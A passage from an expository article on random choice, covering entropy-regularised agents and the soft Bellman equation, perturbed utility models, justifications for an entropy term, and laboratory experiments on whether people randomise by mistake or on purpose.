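V(s′) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′)).

Together these two equations form the *soft Bellman equation*. The agent then applies the logit rule to its Q values. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation as the weight on entropy goes to zero.

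To see the effect, suppose a traveller must choose between two bakeries. The first sells a single cake with utility 2. The second sells two quite different cakes, each with utility 1.5. Let β be 1, ignore discounting and suppose that the walk costs nothing. We start with the last choice and work backwards:

- At the first bakery there is nothing to choose, so V = 2.
- At the second, V = log(e^1.5 + e^1.5) = 1.5 + log 2 ≈ 2.19.
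- The traveller therefore goes to the second bakery with probability e^2.19/(e^2.19 + e^2) ≈ 0.55.

A traveller maximising expected utility would always go to the first bakery. This traveller usually goes to the second, where every cake is worse, because it expects to gain from choosing randomly there. If the two cakes were nearly identical, it would be doubtful whether to count them as two options. With a penalty for departing from a uniform reference distribution instead, the second bakery would be worth only 1.5, and the traveller would go there 38 percent of the time.

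We would also get 38 percent by working out each bakery's value in the ordinary way and then applying the logit rule to the first choice. Akbaş and colleagues treat this as a different method from adding entropy to the objective. As the bakery example shows, both methods randomise, but only an agent with entropy in its objective will seek out places where it can randomise more.

An entropy term can leave an agent's objective without a finite value. Pitis gives an example with two actions that an agent can repeat forever. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of everything that follows, while the risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. Always playing safe is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20, while taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth only −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so the best plan is always to play safe. But a logit agent sometimes takes every action, and if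 the future is worth more than 25, doubling it adds more than the 25 lost by taking the risk. Below a β of about 0.38, the entropy term raises the future's value past that point, and the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. Such cases can't arise under the extra assumption that the far future eventually stops mattering whatever the agent does.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* distinguishes the soft Bellman equation from methods that penalise each update for moving too far from the current policy but leave the original objective unchanged. This kind of penalty slows learning without rewarding randomness in the final policy.

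### Rewriting noise as a cost

Gumbel errors and an entropy term both produce the logit rule, which is an instance of a more general result. In a *perturbed utility* model, an agent maximises expected utility minus a convex cost C(p) that depends on its choice probabilities p. The entropy term is the case C(p) = −H(p)/β. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that for any additive random utility model with sufficiently smooth errors that can take any value, some cost C produces exactly the same choice probabilities.

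The proof starts from W(u), the average total utility, error included, that a noisy agent gets from the option it chooses. The slope of W in each utility is the probability of choosing that option, a result that *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) calls the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. We can then define the cost of any set of probabilities p as the largest value that

Σ pᵢuᵢ − W(u)

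can take over all possible utilities u. Because C(p) is the largest such value, Σ pᵢuᵢ − C(p) can never exceed W(u). It reaches W(u) only when p equals the noisy agent's own choice probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility minus C will therefore pick exactly those probabilities.

The benefit of entropy equals the average error of the chosen cake in a model where utilities vary randomly. Suppose each cake's utility varies with independent Gumbel errors that average zero, and β = 1. The agent takes whichever cake has the highest total utility at that moment, so it tends to take cakes whose errors are positive. The chosen cake's fixed utility averages 1.58 and its error averages 0.83, so W is 2.41. These figures match those in the table.

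The models also give the same result for the two bakeries. A traveller with Gumbel errors and no entropy term slightly prefers the second bakery because the traveller can take whichever cake appeals more on arrival. Pitis points out that econometricians derived the soft Bellman equation from Gumbel errors decades before its use in reinforcement learning. Watching a logit agent over several steps therefore doesn't help an observer tell noise from an entropy term.

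The result is more limited for other kinds of error. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, note that it concerns a fixed menu and known utilities. They study agents who have the same cost function on every menu, where the cost is a sum of one term for each option's probability. Some random utility models, even some with independent and identically distributed errors, have no equivalent cost function of this kind.

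Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the converse of their theorem is false, because with four or more options, no additive random errors can reproduce the choices of an agent whose penalty is −Σ log pᵢ. Yao and Zhang (2026) give a more intuitive example in *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*. Under perturbed utility, making one option better can make another more popular, which cannot happen with additive random errors. Perturbed utility is therefore the broader class on a fixed menu, and some choice patterns would count against random errors as the explanation.

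### A cost that rules some options out

Replacing entropy with another cost can change behaviour considerably. Suppose the agent choosing between the three cakes maximises

Σ pᵢuᵢ − Σ pᵢ².

This cost also favours spreading probability, since the sum of squares is smallest for a uniform split. The condition for a maximum is now pᵢ = (uᵢ − λ)/2. Applying it to all three cakes would give the worst one an impossible probability of −0.17, so the agent never takes it. Applying it to the other two gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If we halve the cost, the agent always takes the best cake, which an agent with an entropy term doesn't do at any finite β.

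In *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, Lin, Yin and Liu (2026) compare this model, known as *sparsemax*, with the logit rule and a model based on the Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy model has the opposite problem of giving poor options too much probability. With its scale set to 1, an option 10 units worse than its only rival still has a 6 percent chance of being chosen, compared with about 1 in 22,000 under the logit rule at β = 1.

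The difference matters for predicting traffic. Yao and Zhang explain that standard models with random errors assign some drivers to every available road, including unreasonably long detours, unless the modeller removes those roads beforehand. A cost that allows zero probabilities can leave them empty without the modeller removing them.

Never seeing an agent take the worst cake is weak evidence for the squared cost, however, because under the logit rule at β = 3 it would happen only about twice in 1,000 choices. Changing the worst cake's utility and watching how often the agent picks the other two is more informative. If that utility rises from 0 to 1, the squared cost gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so the best cake goes from three times as popular as the second to four times. Under the logit rule at β = 1, the best cake stays 2.72 times as popular as the second, whatever the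 worst cake's utility.

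## Reasons for adding an entropy term

At β = 1, an agent with an entropy term values a choice between tea and coffee, each worth 1, at log(e + e), or about 1.69. This conflicts with the independence axiom, which implies that every mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one, so a 50/50 mixture of tea and coffee should be worth 1. The extra 0.69 might reflect something the agent wants, such as being able to choose. The entropy term might instead represent the effort of thinking or learning, or it might only be part of a formula that fits the agent's choices.

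### From IIA to Shannon entropy

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce based a theory of choice on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, someone who chooses tea three times as often as coffee must still do so when water is also available. If this ratio depends only on the difference in utility between the two options, and tea, coffee and water have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then coffee must also be chosen three times as often as water, and tea nine times as often as water. Adding utility differences therefore multiplies the ratios. If better options are always chosen more often, only an exponential function of utility has this property, which gives the logit rule.

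This argument doesn't mention entropy. Fudenberg and colleagues supply the connection for agents that maximise expected utility minus a sum of costs c(p), with the same function c on every menu. At the best probabilities, any two options x and y that the agent sometimes takes satisfy

c′(pₓ) − c′(pᵧ) = uₓ − uᵧ,

where c′ is the slope of the cost. With the squared cost from the previous section, c′(p) = 2p, so changing the rest of the menu leaves the difference between the two probabilities unchanged. IIA requires the ratio to stay unchanged instead. That happens only if c′ is a logarithm, which makes the total cost minus the entropy divided by β, apart from terms that don't affect choice.

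Some sensible agents violate IIA. Suppose an agent thinks option A is worth 2 or 5 and option B is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Under *Thompson sampling*, each time the agent chooses, it draws one possible value for each option and takes the option with the highest draw. It takes A three times as often as B. Adding an option C that is certainly worth 3 reduces this to twice as often, because C wins when the draws for A and B are 2 and 0. IIA also treats near-copies of an option as separate alternatives. Pitis therefore recommends IIA only for independent options, where a designer can add or remove actions without readjusting the agent's other preferences.

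Fudenberg and colleagues point out that an agent's choices from given menus don't show whether it likes having more options, even if the agent satisfies IIA. Justifying the figure of 1.69 requires a further assumption about what a menu is worth.

### Separating chance from choice

Pitis makes such an assumption, and avoids the conflict with independence by applying that axiom only to *chance*, where the environment determines the outcome, and not to *choice*, where the agent does. Suppose two drinks are each worth 1. If someone else tosses a coin to decide which one the agent gets, the toss is worth 1. If the agent chooses between them, the choice is worth 1.69, even if the agent takes each drink half the time.

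The theorem has four axioms:

1. *Expected utility for chance.* The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to *base prospects*, which are plans in which the agent never randomises, and to lotteries that assign the agent one of these plans.
2. *Dynamic consistency.* If two plans start with the same action, the agent prefers the one whose remaining steps have the higher expected value.
3. *IIA.* The ratio of two options' choice probabilities depends only on the difference between their values (Policy IIA). An option's choice probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it (Value IIA).
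4. *Monotonicity.* The agent chooses better options more often, and improving an option never makes the menu worse.

Pitis also assumes that when chance determines which menu the agent faces next, the agent averages the values of the possible menus, weighted by their probabilities. With at least three actions and ordinary discounting, such an agent satisfies IIA and monotonicity exactly when it follows the logit rule and the soft Bellman equation for some β.

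The first two axioms give the ordinary Bellman equation for fixed plans, and Policy IIA gives the logit rule by the multiplication argument above. The new part of the proof finds f(p), the value that a menu loses when we remove an option the agent chooses with probability p. A menu's value can't depend on the order in which we add its options, so adding coffee to tea must give the same total as adding tea to coffee. Applying this to menus of two and three options leaves only one possibility:

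f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

For the three cakes at β = 1, the best cake alone contributes 2. Adding the second cake, which the agent then takes 26.9 percent of the time, adds 0.313. Adding the worst cake, which it takes 9.0 percent of the time, adds 0.094. The total is 2.41, which equals expected utility plus entropy.

The argument depends mainly on Value IIA, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. It fails for an agent that follows the logit rule but values a menu only at its expected utility. If all the options are equally good, removing one doesn't lower the menu's value to this agent, whether the menu has two options or three. But the agent chooses each option with probability 1/2 from the two-option menu and 1/3 from the three-option menu, which violates Value IIA. As the two-bakery example showed, we can distinguish this agent from one that values having options only when it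 can choose which menu to face. Value IIA therefore assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether the agent values having options.

An ordinary utility maximiser satisfies Value IIA except when options tie, but it violates monotonicity because it never chooses the second-best or third-best cake. Pitis therefore describes the entropy term as a design decision about whether an agent should value its own ability to choose. The axioms determine how large that value must be for a given β, but Pitis grants that they don't explain why choosing is valuable.

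### What the ability to choose could be worth

Pitis cites the economist David Kreps, who studied preferences for flexibility in 1979. Suppose tomorrow either tea will be worth 1.4 to a drinker and coffee 0.6, or the other way round, with equal probability. Each drink is worth 1 on average, but a drinker who can wait until tomorrow to choose will get 1.4. The extra 0.4 is consistent with expected utility because it comes from choosing after the uncertainty is resolved.

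The value of flexibility depends on how the options vary. If tea and coffee always became better or worse together, having both would be worth no more than having one. If their values vary independently, with Gumbel noise that averages zero, the expected gain from having both is 0.69 at β = 1. But an agent that knows both drinks will always be worth 1 gains nothing from having both, and the entropy term still adds 0.69. Flexibility can therefore justify the term as an allowance for what the agent might learn or come to want, but not when the agent already knows what each option will be worth to it.

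Caution is another possible reason. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't fully know its own utilities and imagines an opponent who adds an unknown bonus to each option. The opponent wants the agent to do badly but is penalised for keeping the bonuses small, so it puts the largest bonuses on the options the agent rarely takes. The agent therefore mixes its choices to avoid missing out on a good option, rather than because it enjoys choosing. In the version that produces the logit rule at β = 1, an option chosen with probability p gets a bonus of −log p. An agent that chooses tea 70 percent of the time and coffee otherwise expects a bonus of 0.36 on tea and 1.20 on coffee. Averaged over its choices, the bonus is 0.61, the entropy of a 70/30 split.

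### The cost of thinking

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and their co-authors use a model of search to derive the penalty for departing from a prior distribution. An agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If the target set contains one eighth of the options, this takes eight draws on average. They require the penalty to depend only on that fraction, to rise as the fraction shrinks, and to add up across stages, so that halving the possibilities three times carries the same total penalty as narrowing them to an eighth at once. Only a logarithm meets these conditions.

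The entropy formula rests on a substantial assumption that searching in stages takes the same total effort as searching directly. An agent that spends the same effort on every draw doesn't satisfy it, because three halvings take six draws on average, whereas finding the eighth directly takes eight.

A search can also produce the logit rule without the agent calculating any entropy. Suppose an agent picks one of the three cakes at random, keeps it with probability exp(β(u − 2)), and otherwise draws again. At β = 1, it always keeps the best cake when it draws it, keeps the second 37 percent of the time and keeps the worst 14 percent of the time. It needs two draws on average, and it ends up with each cake with the probability that the logit rule gives. At β = 3, it gets the best cake more often but needs about 2.9 draws on average.

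Ortega, Braun and their co-authors describe an agent that tries to maximise utility, runs out of resources at an unpredictable moment and acts on what it has worked out so far. They don't assume that the agent weighs the benefits of thinking against the resources it uses, because that would take more thought, which would also have to be weighed, and so on without end. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have intended to maximise utility minus a penalty. On this reading, the hidden objective summarises an interrupted attempt to maximise utility alone.

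### The cost of learning

An agent may also choose imperfectly because learning about its options takes effort. In theories of *rational inattention*, the agent decides how much to learn before it acts. The usual measure of this effort, the *Shannon cost*, is proportional to the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

Suppose a drinker faces two unmarked flasks, one with tea (utility 1) and one with coffee (utility 0.6), and can sniff them before choosing. If the effort of sniffing subtracts 1/2.12 from utility for each unit of entropy removed, the drinker does best by learning just enough to pick the tea 70 percent of the time. This raises expected utility from 0.80 to 0.88, before subtracting 0.04 for effort. Certainty would raise it to 1.00, but the effort would subtract 0.33. The drinker does not value variety and sometimes picks the coffee only because always avoiding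 it would take too much effort.

More generally, Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* shows that the agent follows a version of the logit rule that depends on both the true payoffs and its prior beliefs. This rule has the same form as the formula for departing from a habit, except that the agent adapts the habit to those beliefs. In the example, a drinker who is more than 70 percent sure that the tea is on the left will always take the left flask without sniffing, while an ordinary logit agent would sometimes take the right flask.

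Observers need to see how choices change with beliefs, because choices made under one set of prior beliefs aren't enough to identify a learning cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, rational inattention models can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model.

Experiments count against the Shannon cost as a general account of how people learn. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, identify its distinctive assumption, *Invariance under Compression*. It implies that a walker who cares only about getting wet should behave the same way whether we list rain and snow as two states or as one. The assumption ignores how difficult it is to recognise each state. If a person wins a prize for saying correctly whether a screen shows more than 50 dots, the Shannon cost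 implies that 51 dots should be as easy to classify as 90, so the person's answers should change abruptly at 50. Laboratory experiments find gradual changes in tasks of this kind.

People in perceptual experiments are also often less responsive to rewards than the Shannon cost predicts, according to *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026). Under that cost, in a symmetric task with two possible answers, doubling the utility of a correct answer should square the odds of giving it, so someone who was right 70 percent of the time should be right 84 percent of the time.

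Caplin and colleagues propose *posterior-separable* costs, which replace entropy with other measures of uncertainty and can make some states harder to distinguish than others. Bloedel and colleagues generalise these costs further. In symmetric problems, one of their special cases gives the same predictions as the additive costs that Fudenberg and colleagues studied. A cost of learning therefore remains a plausible explanation of variable choices, but the evidence doesn't favour entropy as its measure.

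### Entropy as the complexity of a gamble

The entropy term can also measure the uncertainty in the gambles on offer, rather than in the agent's choices or beliefs. Higher entropy then usually makes a gamble worse for the agent. In *Procedural Mixture Spaces*, Rommeswinkel (2019) drops the assumption that a lottery between coffee and the same coffee is equivalent to just getting the coffee, since the agent may dislike or enjoy going through the lottery. If the other standard assumptions hold, including independence, the agent maximises either expected utility plus a multiple of Shannon entropy, or a version with distorted probabilities and a different entropy.

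If the multiple is negative, the formula can explain the Allais choices. For the four lotteries described earlier, it does so with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $2,400 and 1.04 for $2,500, minus 0.01 for each unit of entropy.

| Option | Expected utility | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $2,400 for certain | 1.0000 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| B: $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 | 1.0032 | 0.686 | 0.9963 |
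| C: $2,400 on 34 tickets | 0.3400 | 0.641 | 0.3336 |
| D: $2,500 on 33 tickets | 0.3432 | 0.634 | 0.3369 |

The agent prefers A to B because A involves no lottery. C and D are almost equally complex, so it prefers D, which has the higher expected utility.

Dong and Mononen (2026) study a wider class of costs that depend only on a gamble's probabilities in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*. They discuss an experiment in which people valued a gamble paying $30 with probability 0.4 and $20 with probability 0.6. Replacing the $20 prize with equal chances of $19.50 and $20.50 lowered the average valuation by $0.47, of which expected utility explains less than one cent. Moving those two prizes further apart had little additional effect.

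This is good evidence that people dislike having an extra possible prize, but it doesn't show that entropy measures the dislike. A penalty that only counts distinct prizes would fit equally well. An experimenter could separate the two by splitting the 0.6 chance into 0.59 and 0.01 instead of 0.3 and 0.3, which would reduce the entropy penalty of the split to about an eighth but leave the count-based penalty unchanged. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) proposes another measure, in which a 50/50 gamble becomes more complex as its two outcomes become more different. This measure is harder to reconcile with a drop that appears at a difference of 50 cents and then levels off.

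Mononen (2025), in *On Preference for Simplicity and Probability Weighting*, derives an entropy penalty for complexity by relaxing the independence axiom so that complexity can affect choices, and shows that the same model can provide a foundation for the logit rule. The mathematics of entropy can therefore be the same for an agent who is better off with more entropy and one who is worse off.

### Rewarding information

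In active inference, the added terms concern what the agent expects to observe and learn. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe *expected free energy*, a score for plans in which lower is better. It has three parts:

- *Risk* measures how far the states the agent expects to reach differ from the ones it prefers.
- *Ambiguity* is the entropy of what the agent will observe, given the state it is in.
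- *Novelty* measures how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works, and lowers the score.

Suppose two streets lead to the same café. The sign on one street is always readable, but fog on the other makes the sign equally likely to look like "open" or "closed", whether or not the café is open. The fog adds 0.693 to the score of the plan to take that street. The agent chooses by a logit rule that favours lower scores, so it takes the clear street twice as often, other things being equal. If we remove the two information terms, the agent cares only about reaching preferred states. If we remove risk instead, it acts only to learn.

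An expected utility maximiser also seeks information, but only when the information might improve a later decision. An agent that minimises expected free energy values information directly, so it may accept a worse outcome to learn something it will never use. An agent with an entropy term on its choices, unlike one that minimises expected free energy, keeps varying its behaviour when there is nothing left to learn.

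### Observations that would tell the readings apart

Several of these models give the same choice probabilities on a single menu, but they make different predictions when something else changes.

| What the added term might be | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A value placed on choosing | The agent pays to choose for itself when a random device would give it the same options at the same odds |
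| Caution about unknown utilities | The agent stops mixing once it knows exactly what each option is worth |
| A cost of thinking | The agent chooses the best option more often with more time, and falls back on habit when rushed |
| A cost of learning | The agent's choices depend on its beliefs beforehand, and it may ignore an option that is unlikely to be best |
| A cost of complexity | The agent values a gamble less when one prize becomes two nearly identical ones |
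| A reward for information | The agent gives up something to learn a fact that can't affect its later choices |

A preference for larger menus wouldn't by itself show that an agent values choosing, since someone whose tastes may change would have it too. A sharper test would offer two options whose values are known and equal, and check whether the agent will give up utility to pick one itself. At β = 1, an agent with Pitis's entropy term would give up as much as 0.69. An agent that is penalised only for departing from a uniform prior would give up nothing, although both agents would choose each option half the time. If the logit rule only summarises an agent's behaviour, the agent might or might not give up utility to choose.

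## Whether people randomise by mistake or on purpose

An agent with an entropy term mixes its choices on purpose, but people could have a different reason to do so. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina pointed out that someone might strictly prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either lottery alone. Such a person would do best to choose each lottery some of the time, so their inconsistency would involve no error or change of taste. It would still conflict with expected utility theory, which implies that a mixture is never better than both of the lotteries in it.

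### Mixing as a hedge

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) develops Machina's idea into a general theory. The agent in this theory picks the best mixture of the options on a menu. It cares only about the final probability of each prize and randomises when doing so gives it probabilities it prefers, whereas an agent with an entropy term values randomness for its own sake.

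In one version of the model, the agent is unsure which of several utility functions to use. For each function, it works out a lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that is exactly as good as the lottery. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. Suppose gamble P is as good as $20 under one function and $10 under another, while gamble Q is as good as $10 under the first and $20 under the second. The agent values each gamble at $10. But a 50/50 mixture of the two is better than $10 under both functions, and if both functions are straight lines between $10 and $20, the mixture is worth $15. The agent will therefore pick each gamble half the time.

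The same caution can produce the Allais choices. A guaranteed sum has the same value under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of gambles but not of guaranteed sums.

An agent that hedges in this way violates regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Suppose a third gamble, R, is a ready-made 50/50 mixture of P and Q with slightly smaller prizes, worth $14.90 under both functions. Given a choice between P and R, the agent always takes R, because mixing in some P would lower the value under the second function. If we add Q to the menu, the agent can make the $15 mixture itself, so it stops choosing R, and its probability of choosing P rises from zero to 50 percent.

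Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that every agent that randomises to hedge violates regularity on some menu, unless it randomises only between options it finds equally good. Random utility models satisfy regularity, and so do agents whose objective includes an entropy term. A violation would therefore be evidence for hedging, although a wish to avoid regret can also cause one.

### Answers that change within seconds

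Experimenters usually don't announce repeated questions and space them out, which leaves time for tastes to change. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) removed most of that time in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They gave 80 students ten pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

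Each pair of lotteries appeared three times, mixed in with other questions and without warning. Later, seven of the pairs appeared three times in a row, and this time the students knew about the repetition. The experimenters paid for only one round, picked at random from all of them. If they picked one of the three announced repetitions, a student who had answered A, A, B would have a two-in-three chance of playing lottery A. Students who wanted a mixture could therefore get one by varying their answers, but a student who simply preferred A had no reason to answer B.

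Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent still did when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all of this switching occurred in four "hard" pairs without an obvious winner, such as the one above. Higher stakes made little difference. When Agranov and Ortoleva made the tokens in that pair ten times as valuable, 13 of 26 students at another university switched.

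Each pair also appeared once with a third option, paying one token (five cents) to let a simulated coin decide. Twenty-nine percent of the students paid at least once. Someone who maximises a randomly drawn expected utility function would never pay, because on each occasion the coin is at best as good as the better lottery, and it costs money.

Most of the students also said they had switched deliberately. Two assistants independently classified the students' explanations and agreed on 52 of the students who had switched in the announced repetitions. They classified 41 of these as having switched on purpose, six as having changed their minds and one as indifferent. The most common reasons involved hedging or spreading risk. Students who made Allais-type choices were also somewhat more likely to switch, as the cautious model predicts.

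Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out every random utility model. If people draw new utilities for each question, even when the same question appears seconds later, they will change their answers without meaning to. Paying for a coin flip is harder to explain this way, but fewer students did it.

Similar behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Applicants to German medical schools must submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one ranking counts. The economists Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found that 14 percent of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings. Changing tastes are unlikely to explain this, because applicants submit all their rankings together. Some applicants may have been careless, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that a survey of applicants supported the view that they randomised on purpose.

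### The case for error

People also give inconsistent answers when they have nothing to hedge. If someone is asked which of two lines is longer, only one answer is correct, so they gain nothing by mixing answers. People still make mistakes, especially when the lines are nearly the same length. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Duffy and Smith that found this pattern even when participants had a financial incentive. The paper argues that choices between lotteries work the same way, because the brain computes values with some noise.

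Agranov and Ortoleva had rejected this explanation because differences in expected utility told them little about who would switch after accounting for whether a pair was hard or easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the labels already contain most of that information. Average payoffs differed by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by 15 to 59.75 in the easy pairs. There were no pairs in between, so calling a pair hard was almost the same as saying that its payoffs were close. This is a convincing objection to that part of the argument, but it doesn't explain why people switch when they know that the same question is coming again. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept those results as evidence that some people like to randomise when an experiment draws attention to the possibility, but add that announcing the repetitions may suggest to participants that the experimenter expects varied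 answers.

They then ran three preregistered experiments. In the first, 103 students in Zurich chose between the lotteries in 37 pairs, each of which appeared four times, spread through the experiment. The experimenters used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utility function. As expected, students were less consistent when the two lotteries' expected utilities were closer, including for the many pairs that fell between Agranov and Ortoleva's hard and easy ones.

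The students then saw each of the 37 pairs again and chose how to divide the four balls in an urn between the two lotteries. One ball, drawn at random, would decide which lottery they played. A student who wanted lottery A three quarters of the time could therefore assign it three balls, and could have got the same proportion earlier by choosing A three times out of four.

The students asked for a mixture in 945 of 3,811 cases, but their earlier answers matched it in only 144 of those cases, or 15 percent. An exact match is hard to achieve, because the students didn't know they would see each question four times. Someone who wants A with probability 0.75 and randomises each answer separately will choose A exactly three times out of four only 42 percent of the time. But if all the students had randomised this way, we would still expect about 40 percent of the 945 cases to match. In 581 of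 the 945 cases, the student had given the same answer all four times.

Students' repeated answers varied in 716 cases, and in 352 of these the student later asked for one lottery with certainty, which also favours error as the explanation. Students did mix more on pairs that produced more inconsistent answers, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that both could happen because the two lotteries are close in value to the student. A person who finds two lotteries almost equally good is more likely to make a mistake and has less reason to object to a random draw.

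The second experiment tested this idea with 225 people online, who could choose either lottery or a free coin flip. Halving all the prizes, which brings the two lotteries closer together, raised the share of choices made by coin flip from 4.7 to 5.5 percent. This small increase is in the predicted direction, but it might also arise because people care less about choosing when less money is at stake.

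In the third experiment, 221 people could choose a coin flip that was free or cost 10, 30 or 50 pence. They chose the free flip 11.9 percent of the time and a costly one 4.5 percent of the time. The 4.5 percent is a share of decisions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 29 percent in Agranov and Ortoleva's study, which is the share of people who ever paid. In the newer experiment, 56 of the 221, or 25 percent, paid at least once, although they had about twice as many opportunities. Declining to pay is weak evidence against deliberate mixing, because people can vary their own answers for free.

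How close the options were in value explained coin flips in this experiment less well than it explained inconsistent answers. Participants used the coin for 7.0 percent of hard choices and 5.5 percent of easy ones, and differences in expected utility had no statistically significant effect on coin use. Afterwards, 31 participants said they had noticed the repetitions but hadn't tried to be consistent. Twelve of them described a change of mind, and ten described hedging or something like it.

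### Choices with a clearly better option

The simplest version of the noise explanation has trouble with one pair of options, a certain 103 tokens or a certain 98. The difference is about as small as in the hard pairs, so independent errors should make people switch often, as with the two nearly identical vending machines earlier. None of Agranov and Ortoleva's 80 students switched on this pair, and only four of the 103 students in Zurich did.

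Under shifting tastes or the cautious model, a person will always take the 103 tokens. An agent with an entropy term follows the logit rule, so if it often takes the worse lottery in a hard pair, it should also often take the 98 tokens. This is fairly strong evidence that neither independent errors nor an entropy term explains how people choose between lotteries, at least if the weight on errors or entropy is the same for every pair.

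### Offering people their own mixtures

Several other studies have let people set their own probabilities. In one by Feldman and Rehbeck, 94 percent of participants mixed lotteries at least once, and their mixtures correlated with their answers to questions they knew were repeated. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that much of this correlation came from people who didn't mix in either task.

Giving people a tool for mixing may also encourage them to use it. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) describes an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which the two options were different amounts of money. More than 70 percent of the mixtures participants created still gave some probability to the smaller amount. An entropy term would predict this, but so would confusion about the task or a belief that the experimenter wanted to see mixing.

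Adeney uses a more informative test. Someone who prefers a mixture to everything else on the menu should take it when it is offered ready-made. In an experiment, 900 people first mixed pairs of lotteries, either with a slider or by making ten choices in a row. They then faced a new menu containing one of the original lotteries and their own mixture, and could mix again.

In the basic slider version, participants who had created a mixture put at least 90 percent of the weight on it in only 15 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent if they had positioned the slider at random. In 76 percent of cases, their answers fitted a stable preference with some noise. For example, if they had leaned towards lottery A before, they leaned towards A again when the alternative was a mixture of A and B. But random answers would pass this test about 60 percent of the time, or 68.5 percent given the mixtures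 participants actually created, which weakens this evidence for noise.

Some participants may not have recognised their own mixtures. In another version, Adeney told them that one option in each pair would be either the lottery they had specified earlier or one chosen for them. The share of cases in which they took their mixture rose to 24 percent, more than chance would produce. A minority therefore do seem to want the mixture itself.

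Adeney's test can't distinguish noise from an entropy term. An agent with an entropy term values variety in its own choices, not the resulting lottery, so it would mix again when offered its own mixture, and lean in the same direction as before. Adeney's method would therefore count it as noisy.

### Mouse movements and exploration

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. A path that bends towards the other lottery before reaching the chosen one suggests that the student felt some conflict. Switching was again common. When the repetitions were far apart, 84 percent of students changed an answer, compared with 65 percent when they came in a row.

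In the announced repetitions, the paths bent most on the first answer and were much straighter on the next two. We would expect this if students planned all three answers at the start, but remembering the question would also make the later answers easier. When the repetitions were far apart, the paths bent about as much each time. Among students who never switched on pairs with a clearly better option, the paths bent about as much whether or not the student switched. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign that these students were deliberately balancing their answers across the experiment, but finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence for that. Switching on a hard pair in one condition didn't significantly predict switching on the same pair in the other, although it had in the original study.

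A little randomness can be useful even if people don't plan it, because someone who always returns to a favourite café never finds out whether a new one is better. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, note that several studies have found that people's choices vary more when exploring is more valuable. But choices that look random may have a hidden cause, such as a detail of the question that the observer ignored.

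Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, searched for such causes in more than 1.27 million trials by 1,392 people. They trained neural networks to predict choices in a task where exploring is more valuable when more choices remain. The networks predicted choices better than the traditional model, but choices were still less predictable when more of them remained. This suggests that much of the extra variation is truly random, though the networks may have missed some patterns. The randomness need not be either a mistake or deliberate, since the brain could increase its own noise when exploring is useful, without the person deciding to randomise. That can't easily explain the lottery experiments, where people received no feedback and so had nothing to learn from exploring.

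### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The best explanation seems to depend on how the repeated questions are presented. When questions recur without warning, people's answers poorly match the mixtures they ask for, which favours noise or shifting tastes. People also answer consistently when one option is clearly better, which favours shifting tastes over independent errors. When people know about the repetitions or see a coin on the screen, some mix deliberately, and Machina's idea probably describes a minority of these choices.

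A better experiment would start with two lotteries, P and Q, between which a person's answers vary. The experimenter would then make three changes:

1. Create R, a slightly worse version of the person's own mixture of P and Q. Offer P and R, and then add Q to the menu.
2. Offer to let a computer choose between P and Q in future, at the same rates as the person's past choices.
3. Offer to have the computer always pick the lottery that the person has chosen more often.

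| Source of the inconsistency | Adding Q to P and R | Computer copies the person's rates | Computer always picks the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | P does not become more popular | Doesn't mind | Accepts |
| Shifting tastes | P does not become more popular | Declines | Declines |
| Hedging | P becomes more popular | Doesn't mind | Declines |
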